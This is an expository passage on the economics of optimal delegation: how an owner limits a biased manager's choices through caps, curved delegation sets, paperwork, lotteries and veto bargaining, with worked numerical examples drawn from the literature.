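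V can't be higher than U for more than a negligible set of managers either. Along a segment, U is a straight line, and V starts at a with the same height and slope. If V then rose above U, it would have to curve upwards, and given the weights on the segment, any upward curve strictly lowers the owner's payoff. V therefore equals U in almost every state. The slope of U fixes the average action and its height rules out risk, so the rival rule gives the same actions as the curved rule.

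This also proves that no closed convex delegation set is optimal. To be optimal, such a set would have to contain every action the managers choose from the curved set, including (0.80, −0.20) and (0.50, 0.16). Because it is convex, it would also contain the straight line between them, which runs outside the inward bend. Managers whose states lie beyond the bend would pick points on or near this line, and the owner's payoff would fall. The optimal delegation set is still not unique, because the owner can add options that no manager would choose.

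### What the curve is worth

The single ceiling on the sum is the natural rival to the curve because it is much easier to explain to a manager. Call the ceiling c and the excess of s₁ + s₂ over it x, with x = 0 when the ceiling doesn't bind. The manager cuts each investment by x/2, so each one misses the owner's ideal by β − x/2, and her expected loss is

E[(β − x/2)²] = β² − βE[x] + ¼E[x²].

As usual, the best ceiling equals the average total above it minus the total bias 2β. For c below 1, the ceiling binds with probability 1 − c²/2, and E[x] = 1 − c + c³/6. With β = 1/4, the best ceiling therefore solves

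1 − c + c³/6 = ½(1 − c²/2),

which gives c ≈ 0.653. At this ceiling, E[x] is about 0.393 and E[x²] about 0.272, so the loss is 0.0625 − 0.0984 + 0.0680, or about 0.0321.

Kleiner reports no figure for the curved set, but the numerical solution for the boundary implies a loss of about 0.0313.

| Rule at β = 1/4 | Owner's loss |
|---|---|
| No discretion | 1/12 ≈ 0.0833 |
| Full discretion | 1/16 = 0.0625 |
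| Separate caps of 1/2 | 1/24 ≈ 0.0417 |
| Best single ceiling on the sum, 0.653 | 0.0321 |
| Curved set | 0.0313 |

Most of the gain from linking the projects comes from the straight ceiling, and bending it adds less than 3 per cent. An owner who could observe s₁ − s₂ would still lose 11/384, or about 0.0286, so no rule could improve much on the straight ceiling.

For smaller biases, however, a single ceiling on the sum does worse than separate caps. When β is at most 1/6, the best ceiling is 2 − 6β, which reduces the full-discretion loss by 9β⁴. Separate caps reduce it by 4β³/3, which is more whenever β is below 4/27, or about 0.148. At β = 0.1, the owner loses 0.0087 with separate caps and 0.0091 with the ceiling. With a small bias, the ceiling binds only when both projects are very good, so a manager with one excellent project and one mediocre one can invest as he likes.

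The curved set does better than both the straight ceiling and the separate caps at every bias β between 0 and 1/2. Near β = 1/2, it is almost the same as the straight ceiling. As β approaches 0, most of its boundary is almost vertical and lies close to the separate cap at 1 − 2β. The boundary then rounds off the corner, crossing the diagonal where both investments are close to 1 − (1 + √3)β, or about 1 − 2.73β.

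## Screening without money, and when lotteries are unnecessary

The curved set gives the owner her lowest possible loss without any lotteries, even though risk affects the manager like a fee. Unlike a fee, risk hurts her as much as it hurts him. Any substitute for payments can be judged by how much the owner loses when it makes the manager worse off by one unit. For the same harm to the manager, an uneven split between two decisions can hurt her less than risk does, and so can paperwork.

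### An uneven split between two decisions

Suppose the two projects depend on the same demand, so there is only one hidden number s, uniform between 0 and 1. The manager wants to invest s in each project. The owner wants to invest s − β₁ in the first and s − β₂ in the second, with β₂ larger than β₁. *Multidimensional communication mechanisms* (Koessler and Martimort, 2008) studies the same problem with the scale reversed, so the principal wants more than the agent in both decisions.

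Write x for the average of the two investments and z for half the gap between them, so the first project gets x + z and the second x − z. The two losses are then

manager: (x − s)² + z²,

owner: (x − s + β̄)² + (z − δ)²,

where β̄ is the average of the two biases and δ is half the difference between them.

The manager dislikes any gap between the decisions, and a given gap hurts him equally in every state, so z² acts as a fee. Koessler and Martimort also note that his payoff has the form of a buyer's, with the gap as the price. The owner, however, wants a gap of 2δ. Widening the gap up to 2δ hurts the manager and helps the owner. Widening it further hurts both, but the owner less than the manager.

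This is why the owner has no use for lotteries here. Suppose she adds risk that raises both losses by v. The manager cares only about the sum z² + v, and the owner's loss contains the same sum minus 2δz. For any given value of that sum, her loss is smallest when all of it comes from the gap z and none from risk. Koessler and Martimort (2012), in *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions*, find that the optimal mechanism is deterministic. It is also continuous, so a small change in the state never makes the investments jump.

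A simple rule fixes the gap at 2δ and caps the average investment at 1 − 2β̄, as if the owner had a single decision with the average bias. By Koessler and Martimort's bounds, her loss under this rule exceeds her loss under the best rule by at most ¾(β₂ − β₁)², so the simple rule does well when the biases are similar. But two separate caps, which ignore the link between the projects, give her a smaller loss whenever the average bias is above 1/4.

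The best rule varies the gap with the state. Koessler and Martimort reduce the problem to a differential equation for the manager's utility, with one constant left to determine. Solving it numerically for biases of 0.2 and 0.4 gives the following investments:

| State | Manager's ideal | Owner's ideal | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (−0.20, −0.40) | (−0.01, −0.02) |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.05, −0.15) | (0.34, 0.13) |
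| 0.50 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.30, 0.10) | (0.54, 0.23) |
| 0.75 | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.55, 0.35) | (0.60, 0.23) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.61, 0.22) |

The owner would like a gap of 0.2 in every state. In the lowest states she accepts almost no gap, which rewards the manager for asking for little, and in the highest states she imposes a gap of nearly 0.4. In state 0.5, the first project gets more than the manager wants. Between states 0.5 and 1, the average investment hardly rises but the gap keeps widening, which stops managers with middling projects from claiming to have excellent ones.

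No two states receive the same pair of investments, and the manager never gets his ideal pair. This rule therefore has neither feature of the best rule for a single decision, which gives full discretion below the cap and pools states above it. The owner's loss is about 0.049, compared with 0.052 under separate caps, 0.054 under the simple rule, 0.083 if she fixes both investments, and 0.100 if she gives the manager full discretion.

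### Why delegation always helps when the biases differ

With one decision and a uniform state, the owner gains nothing from delegating to the manager once the bias reaches 1/2. Koessler and Martimort show that with two decisions and different biases, delegation is strictly valuable however large the biases are.

When the biases are 0.6 and 1.2, separate delegation fixes the investments at (−0.1, −0.7), and the owner's loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the owner instead offers a choice between the pairs (0, −0.75) and (−0.2, −0.65), the loss falls to 0.077. The manager is indifferent between the pairs in state 1/2 and picks the first in every higher state because it has the larger total. The first pair gives him 0.2 more for the first project but 0.1 less for the second, where he is already far short of what he wants.

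The same construction works for any pair of different biases if the two options are close enough together. When the fixed investments have the gap she prefers, changing half the gap, z, by a small ε lowers her payoff by only ε² but changes the manager's payoff by roughly 2δε, which is enough to separate high states from low ones. She gains an amount proportional to ε when the average investment responds to the state, so for small ε the gain exceeds the loss. If the biases are equal, she prefers no gap. A gap then lowers both their payoffs equally, as risk does, and the two-project problem becomes the one-project problem with lotteries, where a plain cap is best.

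The owner can do this only if she controls both decisions. Koessler and Martimort also consider agents who answer to two principals. For example, a utility commission may cap a firm's prices while an environmental agency limits its emissions. If the firm reports to each principal privately and its payoff is separable in the two decisions, each principal offers the rule it would offer if it were the only one. If the firm reports publicly, both principals can base their decisions on the same report. Neither is harmed by distorting the other's decision, so each always has a reason to change its rule in a way that makes the firm lie to both. As a result, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium in continuous rules when reports are public.

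### Paperwork

An owner with a single project has no second decision to distort, but she can still make large requests unpleasant by requiring reports, hearings and signatures. This is called money burning. Unlike with risk, the owner may bear little of the burden.

In Ambrus and Egorov (2009), *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, the principal ends up bearing the burden of paperwork, because the manager knows how much to expect and won't take the job unless the rest of the contract makes up for it. Paperwork can still be part of the best contract. The journal version finds that this remains true even when the principal may pay the manager according to his action, provided that the payments have a lower limit, such as a minimum wage. Such a limit makes fees expensive for the principal, because to charge a manager who already earns the minimum for a large investment, she would first have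 to raise his pay for all the smaller ones.

Amador and Bagwell's general theory gives conditions under which an interval is optimal even when money burning is available, and partly explains when the principal should use money burning. *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) adds sufficient conditions for the best contract to include it.

In the uniform example with one project, suppose paperwork that lowers the manager's payoff by one unit lowers the owner's by k units. If k = 1, paperwork is as bad for the owner as risk, and the cap of 1 − 2β is best. If k = 0, she can impose the full fee of β per unit in paperwork and get her ideal investment in every state. The cap is optimal exactly when k is at least 1/2. Its optimality at k = 1/2 extends to every higher k because the cap involves no paperwork, and raising k can only make competing rules worse for the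 owner.

Below 1/2 she should use some. With β = 1/4 and k = 1/4, the best rule gives the manager two thirds of what he asks for, together with paperwork that costs him s²/9 when he reports s. If the true state is s and he reports t, his loss is

½(2t/3 − s)² + t²/9,

which is smallest at t = s, so he reports honestly. In state 0.9 he invests 0.6 and fills in forms worth 0.09. The owner would like 0.65, and the cap would have given her 0.5. In state 0.3 he invests 0.2, closer to the 0.05 she wants than the 0.3 that the cap would have allowed. Her expected loss, including her share of the paperwork, is 5/288, or about 0.0174, against 0.0208 with the cap.

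The saving is modest even though the manager bears four times as much of the burden as she does. Honest managers have to fill in the paperwork every time, not just those tempted to exaggerate.

### When lotteries cost the owner almost nothing

The working paper by Kováč and Mylovanov (2006), *Stochastic Mechanisms in Settings without Monetary Transfers*, contains an example in which lotteries do strictly better than any deterministic rule and can bring the principal as close as she likes to the outcome she would choose if she knew the state.

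This can happen if the two parties feel differently about risk. Suppose the manager's loss is still quadratic, but the owner's loss is the distance between the investment and her ideal, s − β. When the manager reports s, she nearly always invests s − β. With a small probability, she instead invests a huge amount X more or X less than that, each equally likely. She sets this probability to 2βs/X², so that the variance is 2βs. The manager's loss from the risk is half the variance, or βs. This loss rises by β for every unit he adds to his report, just as his fee would under the ideal payment scheme, so he tells the truth.

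The owner's expected loss is the probability of the absurd investment times X, or 2βs/X. For β = 1/4 and X = 100, she makes that investment less than once in 20,000 cases. Her average loss is 0.0025, compared with 0.1875 under the best cap, which is still 1/2. Raising X reduces her loss further, so no rule is best, as in Mirrlees's employment contracts.

No one would run a firm this way, but the example shows what keeps the owner from reaching her ideal in the standard model. Losses there are quadratic and grow so fast that a rare disaster hurts her as much as it hurts the manager, so she can't design a lottery that hurts mainly him. Kováč and Mylovanov accordingly find that with quadratic payoffs the optimal mechanism is deterministic, as long as the distribution of states and the agent's bias together satisfy a regularity condition. The published version, Kováč and Mylovanov (2009), describes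 this mechanism explicitly and generalizes the result of Goltsman and colleagues for a uniform state.

Goltsman and colleagues also show how much the result depends on the owner's commitment. Suppose instead that a neutral mediator hears the manager's report and recommends an investment, which the owner is free to ignore. For every bias below 1/2, the best mediator has to randomise. One optimal rule picks at random between two recommendations, a lower one that is the same for all reports and a higher one that depends only on the interval containing the report. A mediator who only passed on the report or made it vaguer would be useless, because the manager could do that himself, but he can't credibly add noise on his own. If the bias is below 1/8, two rounds of direct conversation can replace the mediator, but between 1/8 and 1/2 no finite number of rounds can.

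### Where an optimal mechanism can randomise

The owner can use Kleiner's Proposition 1 to narrow down which states might require lotteries before she has found the best rule. Like his optimality test, the proposition assumes that the two parties' payoffs have the same curvature. She then needs lotteries only for states in the *convex hull* of those with negative virtual value. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around it.

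The result follows from the optimality test. In a pooling region that receives a genuine lottery, where U never meets the ceiling h, the integral of every convex function against the virtual weights must be at most zero, so the weights must sum to exactly zero.

A region that receives a lottery must have a total weight of zero, because otherwise the owner could gain by changing the lottery's risk. Removing a little risk raises the utility of everyone in the region by the same small amount, so she would gain by removing risk if the total were positive and by adding it if the total were negative. A region that receives a sure action can have a positive total, because there is no risk to remove, but not a negative one, because she can always add risk.

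The distance from a state to the convex hull of the negative states is a convex function of the state. It is zero at every state with negative weight and positive at every state outside the hull. If a lottery region contained positive weight outside the hull, the integral of this function would be positive, and the mechanism would fail the test. All the positive weight in the region must therefore lie within the hull.

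For a single decision, a lottery can therefore help only in states with positive weight that lie between states with negative weight. No such states exist when the bias is constant and the density is log-concave. They can exist when the states form two clusters, because there may be negative weight both below the second cluster and at the top of the range.

Kleiner's Corollary 7 covers the case where all the states with negative virtual value lie on one face of the set of states, such as one edge of a square. The convex hull of these states then lies on the same edge. An edge has no area, so the state falls on it with probability zero, and an optimal mechanism needs no lotteries.

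One application is a uniform distribution on a square, with the owner's bias concerning only the first project. The east edge has negative weight, the west edge has positive weight, and the north and south edges have zero weight.

In a less obvious example, both projects draw on the same customers, so s₁ + s₂ cannot exceed 1. Let the state be uniform, with density 2, over the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the bias be β in each project. The weight is positive in the interior and on the two short sides, where it is 2β per unit of length. It is negative only on the long side, where it is −2√2·β per unit of length. The owner therefore does not need lotteries for any β.

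She knows this before she knows the best rule, which is not a plain budget. If she could observe the difference between the projects, she would cap the total at 1 − 4β whenever the difference was smaller than 1 − 4β. If the difference was larger, she would want to fix the total at a higher level, because the lowest possible total would already exceed 1 − 4β.

### The uniform square

In the square with equal biases, the north and east edges both have negative weight, so Corollary 7 doesn't apply. The convex hull of the two edges is the half of the square in which s₁ + s₂ is at least 1, and Proposition 1 rules out lotteries only in the other half. Yet the best rule, whether a fixed total or the curved set, is deterministic at every bias.

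The virtual weights show why a lottery fails for the states near the best corner, (1, 1), where it seems most likely to help. Pooling regions are convex, and every interior state in a region at this corner would have to lie in the convex hull of the parts of the two edges that the region contains. The region would therefore be a right triangle with its right angle at (1, 1). Suppose that both short sides have length x.

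The interior weight is x²/2 and the edge weight is −2βx, so the total is zero only if x = 4β. The weighted averages must also match. States inside the triangle are on average x/3 from the east edge. Half of the negative weight lies on the east edge and half on the north edge, at an average distance of x/2, so the average distance for all the negative weight is x/4. These averages differ for every x, so the owner could gain by tilting the lottery towards smaller investments. Triangles with unequal sides also fail, since the averages can match only if the sides are equal.

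The disk is even further from meeting the conditions of Corollary 7. Its negative weight covers the whole circle, so the convex hull of that weight is the entire disk and Proposition 1 excludes nothing. The smaller disk is still optimal among all mechanisms, because every line from its edge to the circle has positive total weight, and a region that receives a lottery cannot have positive total weight.

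## Placing risk in decisions on which both sides agree

The conditions that make lotteries unnecessary require the owner and the manager to agree on how much errors in each decision matter. In practice, one of them may care a lot about a decision that hardly matters to the other. Suppose the firm is building a plant and must still decide how much to invest and when to open. The manager wants to invest more than the owner does. They agree that the plant should open on the date that best suits local conditions, which only he knows. But a badly timed opening makes his job much harder and barely affects her. She can discourage him from exaggerating the case for investment by leaving the opening date partly to chance.

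### Why U no longer settles the owner's payoff

Let each decision i have its own bias βᵢ and its own positive weight κᵢ in the owner's loss, which becomes

½ · (the sum of κᵢ(aᵢ − sᵢ + βᵢ)² over all decisions).

The manager still weighs all decisions equally. We now write κ for the smallest of the owner's weights rather than for the curvature of a boundary.

Lemma 1 is about the manager alone, so it still holds, and U still fixes the average action and the total variance in each state. But U doesn't determine how the variance is divided among the decisions, and the owner now cares about that.

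Suppose her weights are 1 and 0.1, and the risk attached to a report must lower the manager's payoff by 0.1. This requires a total variance of 0.2. She loses 0.1 as well if she puts all of it in the first decision, but only 0.01 if she puts it all in the second. The manager's payoff is the same either way, in every state and for every report, so both mechanisms have the same U.

### An upper bound on her payoff

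Let r(s) be the manager's loss from risk in state s. The same risk costs the owner at least κr(s), because κ is her smallest weight. Her expected payoff from any mechanism with indirect utility U is therefore at most

Φ(U) = E[u_P(∇U(s), s) − κr(s)],

where the first term is what she would get by taking the average action for certain. Since r(s) is the gap between u_A(∇U(s), s) and U(s), the bound depends only on U:

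Φ(U) = E[u_P(∇U(s), s) − κu_A(∇U(s), s) + κU(s)].

If all the weights are 1, the first two terms reduce to −β·∇U(s), and Φ is the formula for her payoff used so far. With unequal weights, Φ is not linear in U, but it is still concave, so any local maximum over the feasible U is also a global maximum.

The bound also holds for other concave payoffs if κ is the largest number for which u_P − κu_A is concave in the action. Adding risk without changing the average action can't raise the expected value of a concave function, so the principal's payoff is again at most Φ(U).

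A deterministic mechanism with indirect utility U involves no risk, so it gives the owner exactly Φ(U). If U maximises Φ among all convex functions below h, the mechanism is optimal, because any other mechanism, with indirect utility V, gives her at most Φ(V) ≤ Φ(U).

Kleiner's Theorem 2 uses this argument to give sufficient conditions for a deterministic mechanism to be optimal. The conditions have the same form as in Theorem 1, but the weights on the states now measure how Φ responds to a small increase in U, and so depend on the candidate mechanism itself. With quadratic losses, let a(s) be the action that the candidate assigns in state s, and let c(s) be the vector with components

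cᵢ(s) = (κᵢ − κ)(sᵢ − aᵢ(s)) − κᵢβᵢ.

If a(s) has no jumps, the divergence theorem gives a weight of κf − div(cf) in the interior and f·(c·n) on the boundary, where f is the density and n is the outward normal. The candidate is optimal if these weights satisfy the inequalities of Theorem 1 in every pooling region. When all the weights are 1, c is −β, and the two expressions above are the original virtual values.

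In general these conditions are only sufficient, because there may be no mechanism that attains the bound. With quadratic losses, there always is one.

### Where the variance should go

Kleiner's Proposition 2 shows that, with quadratic losses, the owner should put all the variance she needs into the decision with the smallest weight. A fifty-fifty draw between two actions is enough to produce it.

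To prove this, take any incentive-compatible mechanism and suppose that after some report it draws from a lottery with average action ā and total variance v. Replace the lottery with a fair coin toss that moves the least important decision, j, to āⱼ + √v or āⱼ − √v and leaves every other decision at its average. This changes neither the average action nor the total variance.

The manager's payoff from a report depends only on these two things, whatever his true state. Replacing every lottery in this way therefore does not change how he ranks the reports, and he still reports honestly. The owner's loss from the risk was half the sum of κᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the variance of decision i. After the replacement it is ½κv, which is no larger. If decision j has strictly the smallest weight, she gains whenever any other decision had variance, so an optimal mechanism puts no variance in the other decisions,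 except perhaps in a negligible set of states.

Other lotteries over decision j with the same average and variance would do equally well. But the coin toss never lands more than √v from the average, while every other lottery with that variance sometimes does. This is an advantage if very early or very late openings are impossible.

### An uncertain opening date

For the plant, let the state be (x, z), where x is the manager's ideal investment and z is both parties' ideal opening date, measured from some baseline. The variables x and z are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The owner's ideal investment is x − 1/4. She puts weight 1 on the investment and weight κ < 1 on the date.

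The fee that would make the manager choose her ideal investment is 1/4 per unit. She can charge it in risk. When he reports (x, z), she invests x − 1/4 and tosses a coin to decide whether the plant opens at

z + √(x/2) or z − √(x/2).

The date then has a variance of x/2, which costs the manager x/4.

If the true state is (x, z) and he reports (x′, z′), his expected loss is

½(x′ − 1/4 − x)² + ½(z′ − z)² + x′/4.

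The second term is smallest at z′ = z. The derivative of the other two terms with respect to x′ is (x′ − 1/4 − x) + 1/4 = x′ − x, which is zero at x′ = x. The agent therefore does best by reporting both x and z truthfully.

The owner gets her ideal investment in every state. She loses only from the uncertain date, and that loss is κx/4 in state (x, z). Since x averages 1/2, her expected loss is κ/8.

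She could instead cap the investment at 1/2 and let the manager choose the date. He would always choose z, so her only loss would be the 1/48 from the capped investment. The draw is better when κ/8 is below 1/48, or κ is below 1/6.

The manager's average loss is 5/32 (about 0.156) under the draw and 1/48 (about 0.021) under the cap.

The lottery that brought the owner close to her ideal in a single decision relied on a tiny chance of a disastrous investment. For the plant, both losses are quadratic and no draw is further than about 0.71 from the right date. The risk does the owner little harm because she cares little about the date.

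### Why a sure distortion is a poor substitute

The cap is only one deterministic rule, and the owner might do better with another. A fixed delay can't replace the coin toss, though, if the form lets the manager offset the delay by reporting an earlier ideal date. If the plant opened at z + √(x/2) after a report of (x, z), an honest manager would suffer the same harm as under the coin toss. But by reporting an earlier date, he could get the opening he wants however large the investment, so he would exaggerate x by 1/4. He can't offset the coin toss because he doesn't know how it will land.

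The owner can make a sure distortion work to some extent by choosing one too large for the manager to undo. Suppose κ is 0.01 and she accepts only combinations that satisfy

investment + 3.44 × date = −0.65.

The manager picks the point on this line closest to his ideal. On average, the plant opens about 0.77 too early, and each further unit of investment makes it open another 0.29 earlier. The date is already far from his ideal, so moving it even slightly further hurts him noticeably and deters him from requesting large investments. The owner loses about 0.0069, compared with 0.0208 under the cap.

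But with this line, moving the opening earlier doesn't hurt all managers equally. Those for whom the ideal date is late are already further from it, so the same move hurts them more. The investment therefore responds to z, which the owner doesn't want. She can make the effect more even by choosing a line further from the ideal dates, but this increases her own loss from the date. With the best straight line, her loss is roughly 0.072√κ when κ is small. With the coin toss, her loss is κ/8, which shrinks much faster as κ falls. At κ = 0.01, her loss with the coin toss is 0.00125, less than a fifth of her loss with the line.

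Kleiner's Proposition 3 shows that if the agent is biased on at least one decision and agrees with the principal on at least one other, every optimal mechanism randomises when the weight κ on the agreed decisions is small enough. The proposition gives no threshold for κ.

The randomised rule behind this result generalises the one for the plant. The owner takes her ideal action in each biased decision and uses risk to impose a loss of β·(x − x₀) on the manager, where x is the list of states for the biased decisions and x₀ is a possible list at which β·x is smallest. Her own loss is κ·E[β·(x − x₀)].

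To see why no deterministic rule can do as well, suppose that for values of κ approaching zero, some deterministic rule for the plant gives the owner a loss of at most κ/8. Her loss from the date alone is κ/2 times its average squared error, so that average is at most 1/4. Her loss from the investment is also at most κ/8, so it approaches zero. Because the errors stay bounded, some sequence of the corresponding functions U converges, and the limit belongs to a deterministic rule under which the investment is exactly x − 1/4.

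This is impossible because both decisions are slopes of the same function U, so if the investment doesn't depend on z, the date can't depend on x. Managers with the same z then lose equally from the date, whatever investment they request. They can request more than x − 1/4 without increasing that loss, so the supposed rule isn't incentive compatible. The coin toss avoids this problem because it keeps the average date at z and makes only the variance depend on x.

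Most work on delegation excludes lotteries. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) names Kováč and Mylovanov's 2009 paper and Kleiner's paper as the exceptions. Proposition 3 shows that excluding lotteries can hurt the principal even when both parties have quadratic losses that differ only in their weights.

### The exact threshold for the plant

For the plant, Φ also gives the exact threshold, 1/2. Capping investment at 1/2 while leaving the choice of date free pools states along horizontal segments, on which z is fixed and x runs from 1/2 to 1. By the formula for c(s), the weight on each segment is 2κ − 1 in the interior and −(2κ − 1)/4 at x = 1. These are the single-decision weights, 1 and −1/4, multiplied by 2κ − 1.

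The cap passed the test with the original weights, so it also passes when 2κ − 1 is at least zero. It is therefore optimal among all mechanisms when κ is at least 1/2. When κ is below 1/2, the total weight on each segment is negative, so the cap fails the test. The owner would then gain by making the date slightly uncertain for every manager who hits the cap.

No other deterministic rule is optimal below 1/2 either. Apart from terms that no rule can change, Φ(U) is the average of

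(1 − κ)(x·∂U/∂x − ½(∂U/∂x)²) − ¼·∂U/∂x + κU.

The slope of U in the direction of z doesn't appear in this expression. For each fixed date, maximising the expression is the earlier problem of a single investment with paperwork, where the owner loses k = κ units for each unit of harm to the manager. The best rule in that problem uses paperwork whenever k is below 1/2. This rule is unique because the expression is strictly concave in the remaining slope. Any mechanism that reaches the highest value of Φ must therefore use risk to harm the manager by the same amounts as the paperwork would.

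The coin toss that gives the owner her ideal investment in every state is usually not the best one. At κ = 1/4, the best rule sets investment at 2x/3 and randomly moves the opening date about 0.47x earlier or later. For κ between 1/4 and 1/2, managers with x below 1 − 1/(4κ) get exactly what they want in both decisions, and only those with higher x face a draw.

The table shows the owner's expected loss under the rules discussed so far. For each κ, the "best straight line" rule fixes whichever weighted sum of the investment and the date minimizes her expected loss.

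| Weight κ on the date | Cap on investment, free date | Best straight line | Ideal investment, random date | Best mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0208 | 0.0069 | 0.0013 | 0.0011 |
| 0.10 | 0.0208 | 0.0206 | 0.0125 | 0.0089 |
| 0.25 | 0.0208 | 0.0313 | 0.0313 | 0.0174 |
| 0.50 | 0.0208 | 0.0409 | 0.0625 | 0.0208 |

Lotteries greatly reduce the owner's loss only if she cares far less about the date than the manager does. At κ = 1/4, her loss under the best lottery is only about a sixth lower than under the cap.

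### Keeping to the draw

Suppose the manager honestly reports (0.8, 0.5). The rule sets investment at 0.55 and opens the plant at either −0.13 or 1.13, chosen at random. Once the owner has his report, both would rather open at 0.5, so she has a reason to skip the draw and he would not object. But if he expects her to skip it, he will exaggerate x by 1/4 whenever he can. She would then invest his ideal amount instead of hers and lose 1/32 in those states, which is more than her average loss under the cap.

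The waste in the draw is typical of lotteries that elicit information. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) finds that when no single state has positive probability, stochastic allocation rules are generically Pareto-inefficient, even if they help with incentives. That is, if private information were not an obstacle, some other outcome would make someone better off and no one worse off.

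Even an owner who does hold the draw might cheat by repeating it until she likes the result. The slides for *Equivalence of Stochastic and Deterministic Mechanisms* list two objections to stochastic mechanisms: imperfect commitment and the possible lack of a randomising device. They also quote a warning that departures from a promised randomisation can be detected only statistically, from many draws. A firm that builds one plant would never make enough draws for that. The owner could tie the date to a public event that neither she nor the manager can predict or influence, such as the last digit of a stock index on a day after the report. The manager could then check the result himself.

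The manager must also commit to his report before he learns the result of the coin toss. If he knew that the coin had selected the later date, he could report an earlier ideal date and cancel the delay. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) makes a related point about a single decision with a known distribution of states. If the principal draws a cap at random and reveals it before the agent chooses, her payoff is the average of her payoffs from the possible caps, so she does at least as well with the best of them. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) shows more generally that drawing a delegation set at random can produce only some of the incentive-compatible stochastic mechanisms. With a random set, the agent's action must be his best choice from whichever set is drawn, whereas in a direct mechanism he compares whole lotteries before the draw.

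### What the owner must know about the manager

The coin toss deters the manager from exaggerating only because he dislikes risk. If he cared only about the average opening date, he would exaggerate as much as he would without the coin toss.

The owner also needs to know how much the agent cares about the date compared with the investment. Suppose she assumes his weight on the date is 1, but it is 1/2. The risk then lowers his payoff by only 1/8 for each unit of investment he requests. He overstates x by 1/8 where the form allows it, and the plant gets x − 1/8 instead of x − 1/4. Her error lowers her payoff by 1/128 in each such state, on top of her loss from the random date. If his weight were 2, he would understate x by 1/4 where he could, the plant would get x − 1/2, and her payoff would fall by 1/32.

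## When the agent can refuse

So far the manager has had to accept whatever the owner's rule gave him. But many agents can refuse. A president can veto a bill, and a firm that dislikes its regulator's terms can close. The principal then has to leave the agent at least as well off in every state as he would be if he refused.

With one project, a uniform state and a bias of 3/4, the owner fixes the investment at 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4 if the manager can't refuse. If he can insist on the baseline of 0 instead, he does so in every state. The best investment she can then get is 0, and her loss rises from 1/24 to 7/96. When the bias is below 1/2, the right to refuse changes nothing, because her cap on investment already allows him to choose 0.

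### A floor under the agent's utility

Kleiner gives the agent an outside option worth 0 in every state. With the quadratic payoff a·s − ½‖a‖², this is the same as letting the agent choose the action 0. His Lemma 4 shows that a function U is the indirect utility of a mechanism that the agent accepts in every possible state if and only if U is convex, lies below h, and is never negative on the possible states. Lemma 1 already required the first two properties. U must also lie below h in impossible states, but it can be negative there because the agent only needs to accept the mechanism in states that can occur.

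The floor also changes the optimality test. By Theorem 3, a feasible U is optimal if and only if, for every pooling region Q apart from a negligible collection, there is a number m ≥ 0 such that

∫ V dμ_Q ≤ m·V(s\*) for every convex V that is nonnegative on the possible states, and

∫ U dμ_Q = m·U(s\*).

As before, s\* is the state in Q where U touches h, and the right-hand sides are 0 if there is no such state. In Theorem 1, m was the total weight of the region, but here it can be larger because some negative weight may fall on states where U is already 0 and the principal can't lower it further.

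The proof that passing the test is enough barely changes. The converse again uses duality, but if h is 0 in some possible state, U must be 0 there too, so the proof can no longer use a feasible U strictly below h. Kleiner instead shows that raising the ceiling by ε can raise the principal's payoff by at most a fixed multiple of ε. This is because any U that fits under the higher ceiling will fit under the old one if we lower it by ε and replace negative values with 0.

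### Bargaining with a veto player

Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer who needs a veto player's approval to change a policy. The status quo is 0, and the proposer's ideal policy is 1. Only the veto player knows his own ideal policy, s. She commits to a menu, and he picks from it or keeps the status quo. In the earlier problems, the principal gave the agent discretion because he knew something about what she should do. Here her ideal policy is fixed, so she gives him choices only to avoid a veto.

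If her loss is quadratic and s lies between 0 and 1 with density f, the virtual value is

2f(s) − (1 − s)f′(s) in the interior, −f(0) at s = 0, and 0 at s = 1.

For a uniform s, the weight on U is 2 in the interior and −1 at the bottom. Without a veto, the principal would pool all the states and impose 1. With a veto, U(0) can't fall below 0, so the negative weight at the bottom has no effect. All the other weights are positive or zero, so she should raise U to h everywhere, which means letting the agent choose any policy between 0 and 1.

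Kartik and colleagues call this *full delegation*. The proposer gives up most of her bargaining power under it. If she knew s, she would offer 2s, which he would only just accept, when s was below 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Her expected loss would then be 1/12, half her loss under full delegation.

Their general condition allows the proposer any concave utility u(a) that peaks at 1. Let κ now be the smallest value of −u″ between 0 and 1, and let F be the cumulative distribution of s. Full delegation is optimal if

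κF(s) − u′(s)f(s)

increases from s = 0 to s = 1. For quadratic losses, the derivative of this expression is exactly the virtual value above.

A density that never rises between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition. Suppose the proposer removes the policies between 0.2 and 0.4 from the menu. Veto players with ideals between 0.2 and 0.3 move down to 0.2, and those between 0.3 and 0.4 move up to 0.4. If the density is falling, more of them move down than up, so the average policy falls. The policies also become more spread out, which a risk-averse proposer dislikes. If she is risk-averse enough, she therefore chooses full delegation even where the density rises.

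At the other extreme, it is optimal for the proposer to offer only her own ideal if her loss equals the policy's distance from 1 and the density is increasing. With density 2s, for example, the agent accepts an offer of 1 three quarters of the time, so the average policy is 3/4, compared with 2/3 under full delegation.

Between full delegation and offering only 1, the principal can set a minimum c and let the agent choose anything from c to 1. Kartik and colleagues prove that this interval is optimal if the density is log-concave and her loss is linear, quadratic or a mixture of the two. With quadratic losses and density 2s, Theorem 3 gives c = 1/2. Agents with ideals below 1/4 veto, those with ideals between 1/4 and 1/2 accept 1/2, and the rest choose their ideal. Her expected loss is 0.081, compared with 0.083 under full delegation and 0.125 if she offers only 1.

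When the density changes from uniform to 2s, the veto player becomes more likely to agree with the proposer, yet she gives him fewer options. This reverses the usual pattern in delegation, where an agent with a smaller bias gets a higher cap. A proposer who expects agreement is less afraid of a veto, so she compromises less. Kartik and colleagues cite the funding of the Iraq war in 2007 as a case where a hostile veto player gained discretion. President George W. Bush vetoed a bill that set a deadline for withdrawing troops, and Congress then passed one with vague metrics.

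### Lotteries over policies

The results above hold even if the proposer can offer lotteries. Kartik and colleagues prove this with an upper bound of the same kind as Φ. For linear and quadratic losses and their mixtures, lotteries over policies up to 1 can attain the bound, so the conditions for full delegation and for intervals are necessary as well as sufficient.

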